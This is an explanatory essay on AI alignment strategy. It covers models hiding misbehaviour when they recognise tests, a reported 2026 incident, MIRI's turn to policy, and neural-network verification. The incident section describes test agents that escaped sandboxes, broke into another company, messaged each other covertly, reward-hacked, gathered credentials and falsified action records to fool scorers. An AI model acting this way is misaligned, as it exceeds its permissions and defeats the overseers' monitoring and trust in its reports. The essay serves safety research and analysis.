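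Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 2% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure about 4%, still close to the true rate. But if a later version recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 0.5%. Training will appear to have removed nine tenths of the problem, even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

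Iteration can make this worse. Developers keep the changes that improve test results, but a change can improve results either by making the model behave better or by making it better at spotting tests, and the results alone don't show which happened. This is a milder version of the problem in Kokotajlo's spacecraft analogy, where the software can detect whether astronauts are on board.

The study showed that this kind of awareness is at least partly measurable. Developers could track it and stop relying on a test once too many models recognise it. But a model might recognise a test without giving any sign, so a low measured rate would be only limited reassurance.

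### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, and gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI customer data.

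Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

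METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Some of the 898 test tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents. A few refused or tried to stop it.

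Here, the agents behaved worse because they knew they were being evaluated and were trying to get a good score. Developers therefore can't assume that the kind of awareness seen in the Apollo study always makes a model look safer than it is.

For people who favour iteration, this was a useful failure. The companies recovered from it, and investigators could read what the agents had done and much of their reasoning. OpenAI identified four patterns behind it:

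- reward hacking;
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorised communication;
- agents taking on goals from one another.

It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

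Probably no one could have worked out those details from the shutdown problem, which concerns one agent and its programmers. But theory deserves some credit. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Theorists, including Yudkowsky, had long argued that many different goals would lead agents to seek such resources.

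The history of the incident is less encouraging. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already had a survivable failure, a fix and another try, but it learned too little from them because it treated a problem with the agents' behaviour as an ordinary security fault. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the board. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents had created a new board and regained internet access. The leaders who had handled the outage did not know about the first board.

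OpenAI later tested some remedies. It created an evaluation to measure how often a model would compromise computer systems while attempting the same kind of task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. It also found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at catching this type of behaviour, so the monitor may do less well on a failure that nobody has studied yet.

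Most of the claims about causes and remedies also come from OpenAI itself. METR had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned fixes would work. It could not query the main model, and it had to delegate much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents.

Learning from failure is much harder if the system that failed can edit the evidence. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. These cases came from small tests, and the falsifications were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

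For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models it intended to release. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Staff should now pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

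These changes were soon tested. On 20 September, a research model in training got around the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

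The September breach seems to have been much less serious than the one in July, but the new containment still failed within weeks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that developers should not rely on isolation alone and should train frontier models without live internet access. This is roughly how supporters of iteration say it works. It also shows that fixing one failure may not prevent a similar failure by another route, even before models become much more capable.

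### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, eight days after that breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI would apply them to training, before anyone decides whether to release the model.

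A developer might claim, for instance, that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the company. To support this, it could argue that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would stop it quickly if it did. It might test the first point by trying to get a model to break out of the test environment, and the second by running timed drills. A critic could then attack a particular part of the argument, such as by pointing out that the model used in the break-out attempts was weaker than the new one will be by the end of training.

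A safety case can include a proof, such as one about the operating system's kernel, but it can also rely on test results and expert judgement. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, its conclusion can be false even if all its assumptions are true. People also have to decide whether a safety case is good enough, whereas a small program can check a proof.

A safety case also requires more of developers than trial and error does, because they have to explain beforehand why the evidence from earlier systems applies to the next one and what will limit the damage if they are wrong. In July, OpenAI discovered that its reasoning monitors weren't running on the relevant evaluations, but only after agents had broken into another company. Someone preparing a careful safety case might have noticed this before the break-in.

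The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that respond quite directly to earlier failures. Under the guidelines, developers should remove opportunities for reward hacking from the training data and keep records that agents can't alter. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block training. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions in its reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model.

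OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is close to the theorists' objection. A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so most of the evidence must come from weaker models.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. It had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. However, the reviewers it describes are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a developer under commercial pressure would still be judging its own argument.

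### How a safe test differs from the critical try

Theorists can reply that every test in this section was safe to fail, unlike the critical try. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem. Lear has to decide how much power to give his daughters based on how they behave while he still has it. Similarly, people can watch how an AI behaves while they are in control, but they can't cleanly test what it would do if it could take over. The July agents were trying to get a better test score, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

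Iterators can accept this and still consider the tests informative. Developers can make tests more like the critical try by increasing capability in smaller steps and by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. Anthropic also proposes having researchers who know all the checks build a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. If the model gets through, the checks need work, but if it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Carlsmith also notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from that.

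Looking inside a model could narrow the gap further, since its aims might be visible before it can act on them. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* puts the chance of achieving this sort of basic "mind-reading" at around 50% if transformative AI is less than a decade away. It also warns that developers who shut down or retrain every system whose internals look unsafe may end up selecting for systems that only look safe.

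Developers can measure parts of the remaining difference by recording how often a model recognises a test, how often it gets past their safeguards, and how much more capable it is than its predecessor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an OpenAI proposal to set capability thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

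## MIRI's turn from research to policy in 2024

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would be its top priorities. The change had begun about three years earlier, when MIRI gave up on a research programme that few outsiders had seen. It no longer expects its own kind of research to succeed soon enough. It also doubts iteration supporters' hope that people will learn enough from each AI system to make the next one safe.

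### The research directions of 2017

In 2017, MIRI began exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations (MIRI 2017). The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. MIRI wanted a method that was about as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and align. Soares explained in 2018 that the method did not have to be as fast or as easy to use as gradient descent, and that he did not expect it to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

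This work was less purely mathematical than agent foundations. The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, so good engineers could speed up the work. Previously, MIRI had only known how to use an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares reported that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought this was hard to predict because a successful theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so publishing an idea like that would not be dangerous. Probability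 theory isn't enough by itself to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

The worry was already affecting how people at MIRI worked. Researchers, including Soares, noticed they were shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared. Soares expected secrecy to make it substantially harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, but he thought research would still go significantly faster overall.

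By December 2019, MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the underlying theory. He also said that alignment researchers were working "under a deadline", so it was better to drop a project that was moving too slowly and look for one with a real chance. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

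Agent foundations research continued, and both of MIRI's favourites among its public work that year were in this area. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

### Policy comes first

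MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its existing research on a smaller scale, and debating alignment with other researchers. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI explains why it then turned to policy. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers were also taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In December 2023, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday.

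The update set three objectives. The policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Communications would support that objective, and research would continue, probably as a lower priority than either. Harlan Stewart explained in MIRI's newsletter that the organisation had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about governments agreeing to stop frontier development for a very long time. According to the strategy update, policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

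An organisation can reorder its priorities in this way without deciding that research is worthless. Suppose it gives its research a 5% chance of preventing disaster and a policy campaign a 1% chance. If it later revises these figures to 1% and 2%, the campaign becomes the priority, but the research still has half the campaign's chance of success. Neither revision alone would have put the campaign ahead. (These numbers are invented and are not MIRI's estimates.)

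In a footnote to the update, one colleague at MIRI disagreed with the new order of priorities. They accepted that policy and communications could help in the short term, but argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. They wanted more empirical researchers, as well as theoretical work that could support safety standards.

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (May 2024), Gretta Duleba described the objective more bluntly as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". Her main audience was policymakers and their staff, along with their advisers and the voters they have to please.

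MIRI's end-of-year update was harsher about research than its earlier public statements. It said that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI still supported some alignment work, but it now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

MIRI's priorities stayed the same in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and the governance team drafted an international agreement. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, plus "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year, not much less than in 2020, when its team was largest, so it had shifted its effort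 without shrinking much.

For 2026, MIRI planned to expand both teams, help other people use its existing material, and work out the legislative steps needed to monitor AI chips. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that by June MIRI had started a channel for AI news and analysis. Its governance team had also published six papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. On its research page, MIRI calls alignment research "a fairly small part of our activities".

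### The end of the agent foundations team

The agent foundations team, which Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that the two had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and financial structure but have its own restricted funding. They decided on a complete separation. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and said that Garrabrant and his colleagues would continue as independent researchers.

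Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By August, he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussions about the decision had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and job and grant applications had taken more of it since. He had not yet secured funding, so he set up a page where people could support him directly.

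Demski planned to keep working mainly on agent foundations. He was most interested in the problem behind the Löbian obstacle, which he generalized to when one intelligence can trust another. He wanted to know when an AI would preserve its safety properties while modifying itself, and when people could justifiably trust an AI. Several people at MIRI and elsewhere had told him that continuing roughly the same work would be better than switching to something else.

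The team did not move to a new institution together. Commenters on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter discussed an umbrella organisation that could host researchers working on their own projects. One reported that AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only relatively small amounts, and people seemed likely to keep applying for money separately.

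### The premise that MIRI gave up

MIRI still accepts the first three premises of the argument for theory. It thinks that people will be unable to correct a bad enough failure, that evidence from weaker systems won't make a superintelligence built with present methods safe, and that understanding is what's missing. In its strategy update, MIRI calls for a halt that lasts until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, has "drastically changed". That would be a strange condition for ending the halt if understanding made little difference to safety.

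MIRI gave up the fourth premise, that people can gain the knowledge in time, but only on the present schedule. The update says that MIRI has become more pessimistic about alignment research having time to bear fruit "if policy interventions fail to buy the research field more time". A long enough halt could make the premise true again.

The update also reports that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running a person's mind on a computer, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. On their view, even another fifty years might not be enough for today's theorists. This is a more serious doubt about premise 4 than "within the relevant timeframes" suggests, although they still assume that somebody could eventually understand the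 problem.

### What to infer about theory

One could take MIRI's change of strategy as evidence against theory-first research in general. MIRI's leaders had good reason to want their research to succeed, and they admitted publicly that it hadn't. In 2018, they had money, committed staff and the freedom to ignore academic fashion. They didn't expect the new research to end soon, but two years later it stopped being their main focus. This fits Christiano's worry that theorists who get too little feedback may spend years on the wrong problem. Soares himself listed flaws in the underlying theory as one possible explanation.

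MIRI's 2017 programme was an unusual test of theory because it tried to find new foundations for AI as an alternative to gradient descent, which is much more ambitious than explaining why an alignment method works. It could fail even if theory would be very useful for understanding learned systems. MIRI also says that the whole field has moved too slowly, and the field includes the experimental work that supporters of iteration prefer. Anyone who counts MIRI's judgement against theory should therefore count it against iteration too.

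MIRI's record in agent foundations is also better than its record with the 2017 directions. An employee, speaking personally in the comments on the 2025 appeal, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing. An employee's praise is not independent evidence, and influencing a discussion is much easier than aligning an AI. Still, it would be odd to judge all of MIRI's theoretical research by the part its staff rate lowest.

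A narrower interpretation is that MIRI learned only about the time available. This fits its stated reasons best, since both the 2020 update and the announcement about the agent foundations team refer to deadlines. In an autumn 2023 poll, most participating MIRI researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. Someone who expected it in fifty years could agree with them about the pace of research and still think the research worth funding.

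But lack of time doesn't fully explain why MIRI didn't keep the team. As a commenter on the June newsletter pointed out, a pause is useful because people can use the extra time. Even if smarter people are going to solve alignment later, MIRI should want to give them as much useful earlier work as possible. Lack of money doesn't explain the decision either, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

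A MIRI employee replied that the organisation was open to alignment work that would be valuable only if there were a pause, and still sponsored some. But its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, although the employee thought it did more good than harm. So the decision also reflected a judgement about agent foundations compared with other possible projects. MIRI has not published a detailed argument for that judgement, which could be right even if theory in general is not a mistake.

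The decision might also be better evidence about MIRI than about the research. It depended heavily on the opinions of Soares and Yudkowsky, who are unusually pessimistic about nearly every approach to alignment. MIRI was also unusually secretive, which Demski thinks slowed its research significantly because private work lacks the feedback that public work gets. He notes that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also says it was never clear to him what would happen if MIRI found something sufficiently good. If he is right about the secrecy, some of the slowness came from how MIRI organised the research, a possibility Soares had allowed for in 2020. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct.

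Other researchers drew different conclusions. Demski and Garrabrant continued their work, and Kosoy's and Altair's groups do similar research. One commenter at first thought it was a really bad move for MIRI to drop the team, but after talking to its members decided that having their own institution would be healthier. The commenter's reasoning was that they could set their own agenda and raise their own money instead of working for an organisation that wasn't hopeful about their research. Another commenter thought the split might attract donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

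The researchers most likely to continue were those who already believed in the work and had the skills for it, so the fact that some carried on doesn't show that MIRI was wrong. The small grants to AFFINE suggest that money was still a constraint. The work of those who continued may eventually provide a better test of Demski's explanation. If secrecy was a large part of the problem, researchers who now publish openly should progress faster than they did at MIRI. If they don't, the reason could be the lack of money and of a shared institution, so that result would be hard to interpret.

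## Whether theory applies to learned systems

Progress in theory will help at the critical try only if the theory describes the AI systems that companies build. Critics doubt that it will. Companies train neural networks instead of building them from a theory of agency, existing methods can prove only narrow properties of fairly small networks, and a theorem seems to rule out a general method for checking programs.

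### Trained networks and ideal agents

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, assessed MIRI's research on what he called highly reliable agent design (roughly, agent foundations). He accepted much of MIRI's case, including that people may be unable to intervene once certain advanced AI systems are running, and that we should be very worried unless somebody can describe what such a system is doing in a way that makes us confident it is aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's formalisms would provide such a description, because early advanced AI might well resemble the machine learning of the time.

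Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. Even Solomonoff's and Hutter's models of ideal reasoning, which were very close to what MIRI wanted, didn't seem to have helped with real systems. He also thought approximating an ideal reasoner might take too much computing power or lose the properties that made it attractive. In theory, a network that learns to predict its inputs may count as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, but knowing this might not help anyone work out how the network could fail.

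Dewey saw about a 20% chance that such research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it became mature and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for alternatives, mainly training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted to fund some of MIRI's work, partly because few others would. Soares replied that basic theory helps people recognise which tools suit a problem, as probability theory has done in machine learning. Dewey's guess about the kind of AI system people would build has held up well, since today's leading models are neural networks trained largely on human writing.

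Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a more general reason for doubt. He thought intelligence was probably more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum with a simple equation and prove things about it. Biology makes little sense without the concept of fitness, but biologists can't do the same for it because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its environment. Ngo called the opposing view, that intelligence is more like momentum, "realism about rationality". He later said the core disagreement was about how much we can learn about the AI systems that worry us from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

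In a comment on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo says he now basically endorses a view very close to the one he had criticised, and would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He doesn't explain there what persuaded him, so his earlier argument still needs an answer.

Altair compares his field to the theory of computation, which people worked out largely without experiments. One critical commenter replies that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that researchers can already test ideas about agency on humans and on language models, which are cheap to run. If a theory doesn't describe either, it is hard to see why it should describe the first dangerous AI. The commenter also quotes Soares himself, who expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal inside.

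Altair answers that he does want testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years he doesn't yet have a theory to test. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, offers a small piece of positive evidence. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at a prediction task based on Solomonoff's theory, and he reports that they apparently do, though he calls the connection very loose.

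How much this objection matters depends on what the theory is for, and Rice and Manheim distinguish four uses. The objection is most damaging to prediction, which requires a theory that fits whatever training produces, and less damaging to deconfusion. For instance, the concept of corrigibility is useful for thinking about a language model even if no formula describes the model's preferences.

Theorems about ideal agents are an intermediate case. The results on shutdown apply to any system that satisfies their assumptions, however it was built, so researchers would have to test whether a trained model does. They could offer it many choices and see, for example, whether it ever prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it did, many of the theorems wouldn't apply to it, but it could still be unsafe, and further training might make its choices more consistent.

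### What verification tools can prove about networks

Researchers can also try to prove things directly about a finished network. A typical question is whether an image classifier will keep giving the right answer if every pixel changes slightly. A proof has to cover every possible image altered in this way.

Most tools calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the output is the difference between the two. The output is always 0, but a tool that stores only a range for each unit will give bounds of −1 and 1, because it doesn't record that the units are always equal. Better tools track linear relationships and would give the exact answer here, though they still lose precision at the non-linear steps in a real network. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, a tool can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately,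 but the number of cases can double with every split.

An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

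That is about 94%, but people design these problems so that the tools have some chance of solving them. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than 1,200 times as many. Only 18 of the problems involve VGGNet-16, and some of those allow just one pixel to change.

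The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One set of problems uses two small transformers that classify images, with two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. The task is to determine whether the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by up to one brightness step out of 255. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

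Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be hard to verify. One such network classified 83.54% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.04% that the network was both correct and robust to small changes. For another 6.58%, the tool had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

The properties are also limited. The tools work best when someone can describe both the dangerous inputs and the required outputs with a few numbers. One set of problems concerns aircraft collision avoidance and has five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Another concerns whether safety conditions for a control system hold in every state it might be in, but those systems have only two to six state variables.

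In the problem closest to a modern chatbot, the proofs cover only part of the system. The system has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, however they phrase the question. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and then a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The tools try to prove that this small network gives the right answer throughout a box containing the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. They prove nothing about the language model, which might turn another rewording into numbers outside the box.

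A verification tool can also be wrong. The program that came fourth in 2026 gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues point out that many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

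It may become possible to verify larger networks. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, which aims to develop methods for verifying large GPT models. A new specification format also lets people state properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. But even a tool that could handle any network would need a precise property to prove, and nobody knows how to define "does not deceive its users" in terms of a model's inputs and outputs.

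### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that Rice's theorem makes the whole project impossible in principle. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop:

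1. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program has some property, such as "sometimes prints 7".
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P silently and then prints 7 if P stops.
3. The new program prints 7 exactly when P stops, so the procedure would also tell us whether P stops.
4. Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every P, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

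Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They concluded that no procedure could determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

This doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Anyone can prove that the program "print 7" prints 7, and the developers of seL4 proved much more about a real operating-system kernel. They didn't need a method that worked for every program, because they wrote the kernel so that they could verify it.

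A safety check can also return "don't know". Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a check that passes only programs with a valid proof of safety. If people run only the programs that pass, they will sometimes reject a safe one, which is a real drawback if few useful programs pass.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out verifying a neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops. The network has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all. For VGGNet-16 that would mean testing 256 to the power of 150,528 images, which would take far too much computation. The theorem becomes relevant again when a network works as an agent that can write programs and use unlimited memory. Its designers can avoid this by limiting the number of steps or by checking each action.

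The more serious theoretical obstacle is that verification can be extremely slow. One set of problems in the 2026 competition consists of logic puzzles encoded as networks, and a tool that answers the question about the network also solves the puzzle. Computer scientists believe no method can solve all such puzzles quickly. Again, this limit concerns the worst case, and a network with an understandable structure might be much easier to verify.

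### Shorter proofs through understanding

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested that possibility in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network has learned. The researchers studied 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. In the main version, each list contains four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists.

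The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows 64-fold with each extra number in the list. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Someone who knows this can analyse the attention and the copying separately, treat many lists together, and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

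Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Checking every list showed that the models were right about 99.9% of the time on average. A proof that needed much less computation, growing roughly as the cube of the number of possible values, guaranteed about 95%, and the proofs that needed the least computation guaranteed far less. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

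The main difficulty was small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose a thousand such errors, each of size 0.001, affect an output. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they will mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.03. But unless a proof can rule out the case where all the errors have the same sign, it must allow for a total of 1. In a deep network, it could have to make this worst-case allowance again at every layer.

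Later work has studied slightly more complicated operations. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that learned to combine the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Their proof took a third as long as checking every case, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained how part of a small transformer does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face), and used the explanation to bound that part's behaviour. These results show that understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. But a threefold speedup on a problem that a computer can check exhaustively is still very far from a proof about a frontier model, and all these tasks have correct answers that are easy to write down.

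### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, would use heuristic arguments, which don't have to allow for the worst case. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its structure, treating quantities as independent unless somebody finds a reason not to. For the thousand small errors, it would estimate a total of around 0.03. The estimate could be wrong, but anyone who discovered that the errors were related could revise it.

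Heuristic arguments could help with failures too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, the model will fail on one input in 100 million, and a million random tests will have a 99% chance of missing the failure. Researchers could use a heuristic argument to identify the two conditions inside the network and estimate the failure rate by multiplying their probabilities. If they then found that the same feature causes both conditions, their estimate would rise to as much as one in 10,000.

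ARC also hopes to detect when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason. An AI that does well in training because it is trying to help might look exactly like one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. If researchers had an explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training, they could check whether the same explanation still applied to a new action.

Much of ARC's work in 2025 was still about stating what such explanations should achieve. Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a conjecture about circuits that scramble strings of bits. For strings of 30 bits, about a million possible inputs end in ten zeros. A random circuit should turn about a thousand of these into outputs that also end in ten zeros. If a circuit never does so, that would be an astonishing coincidence unless its structure explains it. Neyman conjectures that every such circuit has a short explanation, and that a fast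 check can recognise these explanations while rejecting nearly all random circuits. If this is false, some networks may have important regularities that have no short explanation.

ARC has also tried to estimate rare behaviour in real networks. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods for estimating how often small language models produce a particular unlikely word. One method uses the model's structure, fitting a simple distribution to its internal activity and extrapolating from it. This worked better than ordinary random sampling, but not as well as a form of sampling that searches for inputs likely to produce the word and corrects for the bias this introduces.

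ARC got a more favourable result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The paper's method estimates the network's average output without running it on any inputs. It works partly because each unit in a wide random network adds up many nearly independent quantities, so its total follows roughly a bell curve. If that total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with 0, its average output is about 0.40. Similar calculations, with corrections for how units vary together, can carry the estimate from layer to layer.

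ARC reports a theoretical argument and experiments showing that this method is substantially more efficient than random sampling. These results support a broader conjecture from 2025 that an estimate based on a network's structure can always match or beat one from any other method. The paper suggests that the method could eventually allow networks to be trained to avoid rare but very harmful errors with much less compute.

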